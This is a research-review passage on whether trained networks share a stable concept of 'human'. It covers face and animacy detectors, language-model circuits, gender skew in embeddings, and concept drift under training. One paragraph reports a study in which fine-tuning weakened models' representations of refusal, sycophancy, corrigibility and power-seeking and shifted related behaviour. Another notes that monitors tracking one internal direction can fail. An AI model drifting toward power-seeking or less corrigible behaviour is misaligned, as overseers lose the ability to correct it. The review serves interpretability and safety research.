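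More data doesn't always make separately trained networks agree. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Such a network can stretch its internal code in any direction, provided it undoes the stretch during reconstruction, so networks with different codes can perform equally well. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of networks agreed on which inputs were neighbours to within the chosen tolerance, however much data they received. With *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, they agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Larger image networks agreed on neighbours without this penalty, so the simple case is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, but it shows that agreement can depend on a training detail unrelated to the world.

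### Typical cases and borderline ones

Networks agree more about common things than rare ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with networks designed to represent the meaning of text, and found more agreement about frequent English words. The pattern fitted an error proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. We should therefore expect networks to agree least about beings that hardly anyone has written about, such as emulated minds.

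Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why networks can put the same things near each other but at different distances. In their model, a thing's representation combines a short list of attributes that apply to it, a weight for each attribute, and some noise. The list is the same in every network, but the weights may differ. If the noise is small, things that share many attributes are near each other in every network, while the exact distances depend on the weights.

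If this model is right, borderline cases are harder to classify than typical ones even when there is plenty of data. A typical human shares nearly all the relevant attributes with other humans, so the weight given to each attribute hardly matters. An emulated mind resembles people in some attributes and computer programs in others, so two networks that weight the attributes differently could classify it differently.

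Averaging over many easy cases can hide such a disagreement, as in the example with the rocks. Suppose 10 of 1,024 test items are borderline cases and two networks share no neighbours for any of them. If the overlap for the other items averages 0.30, the overall score is still about 0.297.

Two networks could have identical neighbours for every item and still draw the boundary of "human" in different places. Both might place an emulated mind halfway between people and programs, with the same ten neighbours. Neighbour overlap would be 1, but one system could treat the emulation as human and the other not. The measure compares where items lie relative to each other, and a system has to do something further to divide them into humans and everything else.

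Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this gap with the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state becomes active when an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. If the state means "dog", the animal has mistaken the horse for a dog. If it means "dog or badly lit horse", the animal has made no mistake. A record of what activates the state fits both readings. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores have the same limitation, because they are built from responses to inputs.

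They suggest looking instead at what the rest of the system does with the state, and at what counts as success or failure for it. That is sensible advice for AI safety. An AI system might have a feature that is active for people and for some emulations. Its designers would need to know whether the system protects whatever activates the feature or treats some of those activations as errors, and they couldn't learn that by finding the same feature in a second network.

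### Shared training data

Agreement between learners is good evidence of a natural abstraction only if the learners could easily have disagreed. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of human writing. Most of that text comes from people who use the word "human" in similar ways, and a model has to learn their usage to predict the text well. Two models could therefore share a concept because both learned it from human writing, even if they would not have learned it from other data about the world.

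Image networks are a partial check, since some of them learn without any text. But people took most of their photographs, choosing the subjects and which pictures to keep, and some of the networks in these studies also learned from human labels or captions. The 204 pairings that Gröger and colleagues tested also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 17 image networks and 12 language models, which together belong to only eight families.

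Usama and Chang list the shared statistics of language and shared architecture among the causes of similarity between models. They also cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that overlap in datasets and tasks makes representations more alike. The nearly stable overlap between Pythia models that differ only in seed fits this explanation, although those models also share an architecture.

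This agreement is still useful. Designers who train a new system on human writing and photographs can reasonably expect it to group ordinary people together, as earlier systems did, without knowing whether the world or the data explains the grouping. The cause matters when the training changes. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from instruments that no person had aimed at anything in particular, would provide a much more independent test. If it still grouped humans together, that would support the natural abstraction hypothesis far more strongly than another language model doing so.

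## How do trained networks represent "human"?

Image networks learn to detect human faces and bodies even from unlabeled pictures, and language models can distinguish sentences that call for a person from those that call for a thing. These abilities don't yet amount to a single concept of "human". Researchers have mostly studied parts of the concept, using ordinary people, animals and objects, and nobody seems to have tested where the boundary of "human" lies in a network.

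### Faces and bodies without labels

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without labelled pictures, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. The training data was one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion connections and trained for three days on 1,000 machines. Its only task was to compress each frame and then reconstruct it, with a penalty for using many units at once.

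They then measured how well each unit separated faces from other pictures in a test set of 37,000. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. Other units detected human bodies (76.7%) and cat faces (74.8%).

These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers used labels to choose the best unit and its threshold, then scored it on the same pictures. But when they repeated the procedure without the training frames in which a standard program found a face, the best unit's score fell to 72.5%, so seeing faces in training had helped, even though they were rare in the videos. Le and colleagues suggested that a baby could in principle learn to group faces in the same way, just from seeing many of them.

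Newer networks do this much better. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied a network trained on 1.2 million photographs without their labels. It learned to recognise altered versions of one picture as the same while keeping different pictures apart. Using a method from brain imaging, they showed the network faces, bodies, scenes and written words to find specialised units, which responded most strongly to one of the four.

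In one late layer, 35.7% of the units had such a preference, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network with the same architecture. When the researchers switched to a second set of pictures, the trained network's preferences remained but the untrained network's disappeared. So in this case training, and not just architecture, produced the representation.

The specialised units also do different jobs. Prince and colleagues switched off all the units for each of four categories, one category at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy on each of 1,000 kinds of object. The losses from switching off one group were almost unrelated to the losses from switching off another, with an average correlation of 0.02.

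A network with separate detectors for faces and bodies may still have no representation of the human they belong to. If "human" is redundant across a face and a body, we would hope to find something in the network that responds to either. Prince and colleagues could easily have missed it because they looked for units that preferred one category to the others. A unit that responded equally to faces and bodies would have counted as neither a face unit nor a body unit.

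The face units aren't specific to humans either. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) found face units in eight networks trained without labels and tested them on 40 kinds of picture. They showed the same pictures to 32 people in a brain scanner and recorded responses in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The face units' responses had an average correlation of 0.73 with the brain region's, and 0.59 when faces were excluded.

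Both the brain region and the networks responded more to animal faces than to ordinary objects, and more to objects in which people see an illusory face than to similar objects without one. A strong response in a face unit therefore shows that something looks like a face. That is useful evidence of a human, but it is also true of horses and some household objects.

Cartoon faces and isolated eyes gave a different result. The brain region responded more strongly to both than to ordinary objects. Only one of the eight networks clearly did the same for cartoon faces, and four responded more strongly to the objects. For eyes, four networks matched the brain region and three showed the opposite pattern. The networks differed from the brain region and from each other even though all eight had the same design, were trained on the same collection of photographs, and responded strongly to photographs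 of faces.

### Humans and other animals

The human brain represents animacy as a matter of degree, with humans at the top. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, scanned 17 people as they looked at pictures. They trained a classifier to detect from brain activity whether a picture showed something animate, then measured how strongly it classified new pictures as animate. Humans scored highest. Reptiles and insects were, on average, classified as inanimate, although the participants presumably knew that insects are alive.

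Thorat and colleagues considered two explanations for this scale. Some animals might look more like typical animals, which they measured partly by how confidently an image network classified each as animate. Or people might attribute more of a mind to some animals, which they measured by asking 16 people how much each animal could think and feel. They chose 12 animals for which the network's scores and the ratings were nearly unrelated.

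Both explanations were partly right. The brain's scale correlated at 0.30 with the ratings of thought and feeling and at 0.16 with the image network's score. Combining these with a second measure of appearance, based on people's reaction times, raised the correlation to 0.37, close to the maximum of 0.39 that the noise in the data allowed.

An image network can therefore learn part of the scale from how things look, but people's brains also respond to how much of a mind they think a thing has. Photographs contain little direct information about that. Text contains much more, because people often write about what others think and feel, so we might expect language models to represent the mental side of "human" better than image networks do.

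### Persons and things in language models

The most detailed study of this kind in language models is *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026). It looked for the parts of a model that handle *animacy*, which linguists use to mean being alive, sentient or capable of intentional action. It used *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ in a single word. For example, "engineer" is a good continuation of "The bridge was inspected by the", while "storm" is a good continuation of "The bridge was flooded by the".

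They asked another language model for suitable nouns and verbs, checked these by hand and filtered the resulting sentences for plausibility. This left 9,532 pairs that all four models under study could process in the same way. For each sentence, they averaged the model's raw scores for several hundred animate nouns and subtracted the average for a similar list of inanimate nouns to get a difference, m. A model handled a pair correctly if m was positive for the "inspected" sentence and negative for the "flooded" one. The four models were correct on between 45% and 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance.

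The researchers then searched for a *circuit*, a subset of a model's internal connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. They ran the model on the "flooded" sentence but replaced the activity on selected connections with the activity from the "inspected" sentence. If those connections carry the relevant information, the model should now expect an engineer. The *faithfulness* of the circuit is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

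faithfulness = (m_patched − m_flooded) / (m_inspected − m_flooded).

For example, if m is −1 for the "flooded" sentence and +1 for the "inspected" one, and the replacement raises it from −1 to 0.7, the faithfulness is 1.7/2, or 85%. Punzo and colleagues required this level. Qwen 3 4B reached it with 1.74% of its connections. GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%, much larger shares than in the circuits researchers have found for tasks such as naming a country's capital.

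Disabling the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 10% in every model, whereas disabling 20 random ones had little effect. Repeating the search with different examples found nearly the same circuit each time. Information about the verb was present in the earliest layer, but only later layers turned it into a preference for one kind of noun.

The circuits were much less reliable on other tasks. Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentences from a different collection, then with proper names in place of common nouns, and then with both changes. The table gives each circuit's accuracy as a percentage, with the whole model's in brackets.

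| Model | New sentences | Proper names | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

The whole models handled both changes, so they must have used connections outside the circuits. A second search, using proper names, found circuits that overlapped with the old ones by roughly 40% to 70%. Searching for a concept with one kind of sentence would therefore have found only part of what the model uses. Qwen's circuit, the smallest, also did worst on new sentences, so a compact circuit may just fit its test too closely.

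The study is also weaker evidence about "human" than its subject suggests. All the animate nouns were words for persons, such as "officer", "farmer" and "detective", because Punzo and colleagues wanted to contrast people who act on purpose with causes that don't. The study therefore compared persons only with things, and a model that treated dogs, robots and Neanderthals exactly like engineers would have done just as well.

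The circuit might represent something closer to "agent" than to "person". It responds to the verb, and the subject of "inspected" can be anything able to inspect, such as a drone inspecting a bridge. "Agent" includes some machines and animals, and in most sentences it excludes a newborn baby.

An earlier study, *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024), came closer to testing humans against animals, partly by accident. It asked seven models to choose the more acceptable of two sentences from a standard collection. In one pair, the correct choice is "The glove was noticed by some woman", and the other sentence replaces "woman" with "mouse". A mouse is animate and can notice a glove, so the item rewards a preference for humans rather than just animate things. GPT-4 scored about as well as people on sentences of this form, while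 the smaller models were about 20 points behind. But the overall score mixes such items with others that contrast people with objects, and a model could prefer "woman" because its training text describes women noticing things more often than mice.

Ranaldi and colleagues also gave the models 60 stories about either a person or an object that behaves like one. In one, an apple pie discusses recipes with a granny. The models rated how surprising each part was on a scale from 0 to 30. They rated the talking pie as surprising at first and much less so later, and the brain activity of human listeners in an earlier experiment had shown the same pattern. By the third mention, the largest models rated the pie and a human confectioner about equally surprising.

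A model's rating of its own surprise is weak evidence about its internal workings, but the result suggests that a model can expect person-like behaviour from something without classing it as human, since nothing in the stories turns the pie into a human. If so, these models already separate "behaves like a person" from "is a human being" to some degree, even though the two go together in most of their training text.

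### People among other objects

Psychologists also study concepts through judgements of similarity. They show someone three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a banana, and ask which is the odd one out. With enough answers, they can work out the dimensions that explain the choices. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind people's judgements of natural objects, including one labelled "body-related or people-related" and separate ones for animals and for body parts. People therefore seem to compare things partly by their connection with humans, as distinct from their connection with animals.

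*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same task to AI models. It collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, given descriptions, and from Gemini Pro Vision, given pictures. Again, 66 dimensions explained most of the choices. Those for animals, food and electronics matched dimensions that people use. People relied more on colour and shape, while the models had some narrower categories of their own, such as headwear and livestock.

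The match with people is moderate. Du and colleagues compared two other models' similarities between 48 objects with those implied by people's judgements. The correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which handles pictures and text, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which handles only text. They also report correlations of up to 0.90, but these measure how well the 66 dimensions reproduce the judgements of the same people or model they were derived from.

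Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.70, but similarity measured directly from its internal activity correlated with them at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the two correlations were almost the same. A model can therefore answer like a person while representing objects rather differently internally, at least by this simple measure of similarity.

A model trained only on text can learn a good deal about how people group things. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of objects and asked for the matching word. They used its internal activity to predict which of three objects people would call the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, no method could exceed 67.7%, so the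 predictions got a little over halfway from chance to the best possible score.

Each of these figures is an average over many objects, most of which have little to do with people, so none of them measures the match on "human" in particular.

### The typical person

Writers don't use the word "person" equally for women and men, even though it applies equally to both. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) studied *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers that summarises the words it tends to appear with. Words with similar lists appear in similar contexts. On a scale where identical usage scores 1, "scientist" and "researcher" have a similarity of 0.77, while "scientist" and "instead" score 0.04.

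Bailey and colleagues used word embeddings trained on over 630 billion words of web pages to compare 30 words for people, such as "human" and "somebody", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average difference was only 0.017, but it was consistent enough to count as a medium-sized effect by the usual standards (d = 0.465). This effect was smaller than the well-known association of science with men and the arts with women (d = 1.24).

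The study found the same tendency in 538 words for personality traits and 252 verbs for things people do. Words for men were about as close to stereotypically feminine traits as to masculine ones, while words for women were closer to the feminine traits. In this text, men seem to be associated with the full range of human traits and women with a narrower set.

*Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024) confirmed the association between "person" and men, and also found that "person", "woman" and "man" are all more closely associated with White people. Grammar may contribute to the association with men in some languages. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) explains that French uses masculine forms for mixed groups and for people whose gender is unknown, and that psychologists have found such forms lead readers to picture men.

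Recent language models have inherited at least some related associations. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) tested about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, from older word embeddings to current chatbots. In all 12, terms with more masculine associations tended to be more abstract, with an average correlation of 0.17. For single words, the correlation was half as large, and it was slightly negative in one model. The study didn't test whether "person" is closer to "man" than to "woman" in these models, so the evidence for Bailey and colleagues' result still comes mainly from word embeddings, which are much simpler than recent language models.

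A skewed idea of the typical human needn't change who a model counts as human, and nothing in these studies suggests that a language model would deny that a woman is human. The skew would matter more in a system that judged how human something was by comparing it with a typical example, because such a system would be more likely to misjudge people who differ from that example.

The skew toward "man" also suggests that the concept in these embeddings comes partly from how people write. About half of all people are women, so if the embeddings summarised people themselves, we would not expect "person" to be closer to "man" than to "woman".

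### Human authors and machine authors

Researchers have also examined whether language models can distinguish humans from AI systems, though only as authors. *Represented but misread* (2026) used short German chat messages, segments of German newspaper articles and German textbook summaries, some written by people and some by AI. The models' internal activity contained enough information to separate the two kinds of author, as did ordinary features of the texts' vocabulary and style.

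But no single direction in a model's activations separated human from AI authors across all three sets, and some properties that marked AI writing in one set marked human writing in another. The models seem to have represented several local differences in style rather than a general feature for "written by a human".

When asked directly who had written a text, the models also gave answers that didn't reflect what they represented internally, and several tended to get the order backwards. This is a small example of the gap between having a concept and using it. But the task was a judgement about style, and a model could fail at it while still correctly representing a novelist as human and a chatbot as not human.

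### The untested boundary

No published study appears to have tested whether language models count embryos, brain-dead patients, Neanderthals or emulated minds as human. These are the cases where the candidate concepts of "human" differ.

Asking models what they count as human would be a start, but their answers might be a poor guide to how they represent the concept. Developers train chatbots to be careful on controversial subjects, so an answer about embryos may reflect that training more than how the model sorts beings when it isn't discussing the question. The German texts show that a model's answers can also differ from what it represents.

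Looking inside has its own difficulty. Researchers often train a simple classifier on a network's activity, using clear examples, and then apply it to new cases. Suppose that a network records two properties of each thing, a human body b and a human-type mind m, and that both equal 1 for ordinary people and 0 for furniture. A researcher who trains a classifier on people and furniture could end up with any rule of the form

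w·b + (1 − w)·m > ½,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Every such rule sorts the examples perfectly. An emulated mind has m = 1 and b = 0, so it counts as human if w is below ½. A living body that has permanently lost its mind counts as human if w is above ½. A common way of choosing between rules is to put the boundary halfway between the two groups of examples. That makes w exactly ½ and leaves both difficult cases on the line.

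More examples would move the line, but the researcher would have to label them. Suppose the researcher adds corpses (b = 1, m = 0) and labels them "not human". The weight w then can't exceed ½, and if w is below ½, the classifier counts emulated minds as human. The researcher's decision about corpses would have determined how the classifier treats emulations, but the researcher might mistake the result for a discovery about the network.

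A better test would follow Landau and Keren's advice and examine how the network uses its own representation. Researchers could write minimal pairs in which the difficult case replaces an ordinary person, alter the activity that seems to represent "human", and see whether this changes the model's predictions or decisions about the being described. Punzo and colleagues' results suggest repeating this with several kinds of sentence, since a mechanism that works in one kind may contribute little in another.

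## Do concepts stay the same as a model is trained further or enlarged?

A concept's position in a network's activity and the things it applies to can change independently. Researchers have often measured changes in position, and found a lot of change during a model's initial training and usually much less afterwards. In most of these studies, the network kept enough information to draw the old distinctions. But nobody seems to have measured whether "human" still applies to the same beings.

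### Place and extension

Suppose a network's activity consists of two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. Ordinary people are at (1, 0), furniture is at (0, 0) and an emulated mind is at (0.4, 0). The direction from furniture to people is horizontal. If the network treats anything more than halfway from furniture to people as human, it doesn't treat the emulation as human.

Suppose further training rotates the whole plane by a quarter turn. People are now at (0, 1) and the emulation is at (0, 0.4). The concept has changed *place*, because the direction from furniture to people is now vertical. Its extension is the same, since people are still past the halfway point and the emulation still isn't. But anyone who still applied the old rule, which uses only the horizontal coordinate, would conclude that the network no longer represented anything as human.

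Suppose instead that training leaves people and furniture where they were and moves the emulation to (0.6, 0). The direction from furniture to people hasn't changed, but the emulation now counts as human.

Researchers usually measure place by the *cosine* between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. To check whether the information has survived, they train a new classifier on the changed network and test whether it can sort the same labelled examples. A classifier trained on people and furniture would score 100% after either of the changes above, so this test would not detect the emulation's move.

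The researchers' labels also determine in advance which beings count as human. A perfect score shows that someone can recover the old concept from the new network, which is what Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about. But the network itself may no longer sort beings that way.

An instruction in words depends mainly on which things the concept covers. A tool that monitors one direction inside the network also depends on where the network represents the concept, so it could fail even if the system's concept of "human" did not change.

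### Features across pretraining

*Pretraining* is a language model's initial training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Some developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during this training. A researcher could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but separate autoencoders often find different features even in the same network, so it would be hard to tell which differences came from changes in the model.

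A *crosscoder* avoids this problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints together. If x_c is the activity of checkpoint c on some text, the crosscoder calculates

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activity as

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

Here f lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder learns a separate E_c and D_c for each checkpoint, so a feature can have a different direction in each one. But a feature has only one level of activity for a given text across all checkpoints, so the set of texts that activate it cannot change. If a model gradually came to apply a concept to more things, the crosscoder would probably show an old feature fading and a new one replacing it.

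In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on checkpoints of three language models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They studied how the models choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "don't" after "The granddaughters of every customer". For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect.

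Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and its most important features changed too. After 1 billion tokens, many of them responded to particular words or parts of words, such as "woman" or the ending "-ists". By 4 billion, more of them responded to whole classes of word, including one that responded to plural nouns that mostly describe humans, such as "people", "students" and "bloggers". New features kept appearing up to 286 billion tokens, long after accuracy had levelled off.

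These changes only partly look like a concept of people forming out of fragments, because they did not all go in one direction. The feature for human plurals had 68% of its effect at 4 billion tokens and 30% at 286 billion. A feature for the word "man" had 52% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A simple word detector therefore became important again after the more abstract feature had appeared.

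OLMo provides better evidence of stability. A feature for plural nouns that describe people by their jobs or attributes had almost no effect after 4 billion training tokens. Its effect was the same at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, so it stayed important while training grew about ninetyfold.

All these features matter for grammar, and a model can choose the right verb without knowing who is human. Bayazit and colleagues also named each feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly. This is a good way to find a concept's typical cases, but it can't show whether the feature would respond to "androids" or "Neanderthals".

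A feature's apparent history can also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder covers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the part of a model that turns its final activity into word predictions. In two Pythia models, many features peaked early and then faded when the crosscoder included checkpoints from near the start of training, although the models themselves were the same with or without those checkpoints.

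### "Human" in an image network

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked about 1,000 visual concepts, including one labelled "human". Each concept was a set of photographs in which people had drawn a box around something and given it the concept's label. They trained a CLIP network, which learns to match pictures with captions, and compared its later checkpoints with the one from the tenth pass through the data.

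For each concept, they calculated an *axis*, the average direction of its photographs in the network's activity, and a *span*, the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the axis and any of the photographs.

By the end of training, the axes in the network's last block had rotated by roughly 70 to 83 degrees (cosine distances of about 0.65 to 0.87), so "human" and all the other plotted concepts had changed position almost completely. The average span in that block fell from about 0.61 to 0.28, which means the network's representations of the photographs for each concept became more alike. The span for "human" changed less than almost any other concept's.

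This is the closest any of these studies comes to tracking "human" itself, but it gives very little evidence about which things count as human. The region defined by an axis and span is much too loose to act as a boundary. Tang and colleagues tested such regions in a published CLIP network, using equal numbers of pictures with and without each concept. Only about 55% of the pictures that fell inside a concept's region showed the concept. The people labelled "human" are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone who draws a box around a man will often label it "man" instead.

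### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers train language models further to make them more useful. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, researchers call this reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*.

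*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) gives the clearest example of a concept that moved without being lost. It compares the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The concept was the difference between 200 prompts that call for reasoning and 200 that call for recalling a fact.

In each of the 28 layers, Nabi found the direction from the average recall prompt to the average reasoning prompt. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The cosine was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15 and partly recovered after that. Yet new classifiers separated recall prompts from reasoning prompts almost perfectly in both models, reaching at best 99.75% accuracy before the extra training and 99.5% after it.

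The low cosine is unlikely to be just an artefact of how Nabi estimated the directions. Two different methods of finding the direction within the original model gave similar results, with an average cosine of 0.85. But the concept may be shallow, since a classifier that saw only the prompts' vocabulary was right 96% of the time.

Tang and colleagues found almost no movement when they used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, also on school mathematics, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every layer they examined, the axes of 18 concepts moved by an average cosine distance of less than 0.000007. Their training was light, at 750 steps on 500 problems, and raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%. Nabi didn't train the second model, which may differ from the first in other ways, so it is hard to know how much of the large rotation came from reinforcement learning.

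One of the 18 concepts covered words for people in mathematics problems, and it showed one of the clearest changes. Its span shrank in layer 27, and the strength of its activity changed in some middle layers, while a similar concept for countable objects stayed fairly stable. The largest change was for the word "minute", whose span fell by 16%, from 0.711 to 0.594.

These changes may not mean much, because a span depends entirely on the example farthest from the axis. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of examples typically shrank a span by 17% to 29% with no change to the model. A couple of unusual sentences could therefore explain the result for "minute". Tang and colleagues treat their findings about training as hypotheses for others to test.

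They also trained Qwen2-VL to answer questions about images, using an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The axes of its visual concepts moved by about 0.026 in the last layer and hardly at all in earlier ones. For comparison, two axes computed from different sets of 50 pictures of the same concept typically differ by 0.014.

The type of training seems to matter more than the amount. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It tracked seven concepts related to the models' behaviour: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems.

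For each concept, they collected examples with and without the behaviour and measured the distance between the two groups' average activity. They then calculated

separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages. A ratio below 1 means that the network represents the groups less distinctly than before.

Supervised fine-tuning compressed several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, but left stereotypes and coordination fairly stable. Reinforcement learning largely preserved all seven concepts. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions reduced the damage from fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, for example, strengthening a weak penalty raised the ratio for refusal from 0.87 to 0.92.

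Fine-tuning also changed behaviour more than reinforcement learning did. Across 60 combinations of model and behavioural measure, fine-tuning shifted scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning. Changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour, and the absolute correlation ranged from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking.

A compressed concept can still apply to the same things. If training shrank everything in the two-number example by 13%, people would be at (0.87, 0) and the emulation at about (0.35, 0), still short of the halfway point. The correlations suggest that compression matters in practice, but they don't show that it causes the change in behaviour. Elcock and colleagues found that some behaviours partly recovered during fine-tuning even as the network's activity kept moving away from where it started.

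Later layers often changed most in these studies. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found the same in two families of models retrained over five generations. Initial training may be different. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) found that features in image networks move between layers mainly early in training, and that the deeper layers settle first. Deep layers may therefore settle early in pretraining but still change most in later training. That would complicate the search for "human", since researchers often look for abstract concepts in those layers.

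### Larger models

A concept's location inside a model has no obvious equivalent in a larger version of that model. Researchers can compare only how each model arranges concepts relative to each other, as they do with separately trained networks.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the similarities between emotions. Llama 3.2 3B and the larger Llama 3.1 8B matched most closely of the 15 pairs of models, with a correlation of 0.92. This is encouraging, but the study attributes the match to the models' shared design, data and training methods, so it doesn't show that a concept would survive an increase in size combined with new data.

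Larger models may also organise their activity more by meaning. *Beyond Language* (2026) tested whether five models represent a concept similarly when it appears in different forms, such as words and symbols. The correlation between shared meaning and similar activity rose from 0.10 to 0.20 as the models got larger. Similar activity was still much more strongly correlated with surface form, at 0.43 to 0.53.

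Apparent trends with model size can also come from how researchers measure them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined how well researchers could steer a model towards a chosen concept by altering its internal activity. Larger models seemed easier to steer, but the trend disappeared when the study used better controls and 24 concepts.

### When one feature becomes several

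A larger sparse autoencoder often replaces a single feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with no feature for punctuation marks in general. If θ is the set of things that activate the broad feature, and θ₁ to θ_r are the sets for the narrower ones, then

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θ_r,

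with almost no overlap between the narrower sets, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) puts it. The narrower features together cover the same things as the old one.

In *feature absorption*, the broad feature survives but stops activating in some cases where it applies. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates this with India and Asia. A text about India could activate both an "India" feature and an "Asia" feature. But if the "India" feature also carries the information that India is in Asia, the "Asia" feature can stay inactive, and the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activity equally well with one active feature instead of two. Because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, it tends to learn an "Asia" feature that responds to everywhere in Asia except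 India.

A "human" feature could develop the same kind of gap. It might respond to most people but not to doctors or children, because narrower features already cover them. A researcher who relied on that feature alone might wrongly conclude that the model didn't classify children as human.

When a feature splits because researchers enlarged the autoencoder, the model hasn't changed, so the split can't show that a concept has divided inside it. Absorption can also be explained without reference to the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that both effects follow from what autoencoders are optimised to do. Autoencoders turn a hierarchy of features into separate categories that never occur together, because these are easier to represent with few active features.

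The narrower features could still correspond to real distinctions in the model, since a model that can predict text about doctors and children surely represents some differences between them. But the model may also use the general category that the larger autoencoder leaves out. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this point about punctuation, where the missing general feature may be the one that affects the model's behaviour.

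To see a concept divide inside a model, researchers need to change the model while using the same tool to find its features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this by taking an autoencoder trained on a small model, Gemma 3 1B, and applying it to fine-tuned versions of that model. Any change in the features must then come from the model.

Järve and colleagues explain that a fixed autoencoder has a different weakness. If an old feature no longer responds as it did, the concept may have disappeared, rotated or split. They therefore also train a new autoencoder on each version of the network and count a feature as surviving if either method finds it.

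*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* gives a possible example of a concept spreading out. After its autoencoders were updated to fit the retrained Pythia models, they again reconstructed the models' activity well, but a classifier using only the few most informative features still did worse than before. A classifier using all the features did not, so the information was still there but spread across more features. The model may have reorganised its concepts, or the updated autoencoder may just have divided the same information differently.

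More convincing evidence would come from how the model uses its features. For "human", researchers could check whether an early checkpoint has one direction that represents both having a human body and having a human-type mind, and whether a later checkpoint has a separate direction for each. They could then alter each later direction separately. If altering one mainly changed predictions about medical treatment and altering the other mainly changed predictions about conversation, the concept would have split in a way that affected the model's predictions.

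### Familiar data and new kinds of beings

The changes in all these studies are poor stand-ins for the refinements to a world model that might disrupt the concept "human". They alter a network's weights using data about familiar things, and none introduces a new kind of being or a new theory of physics.

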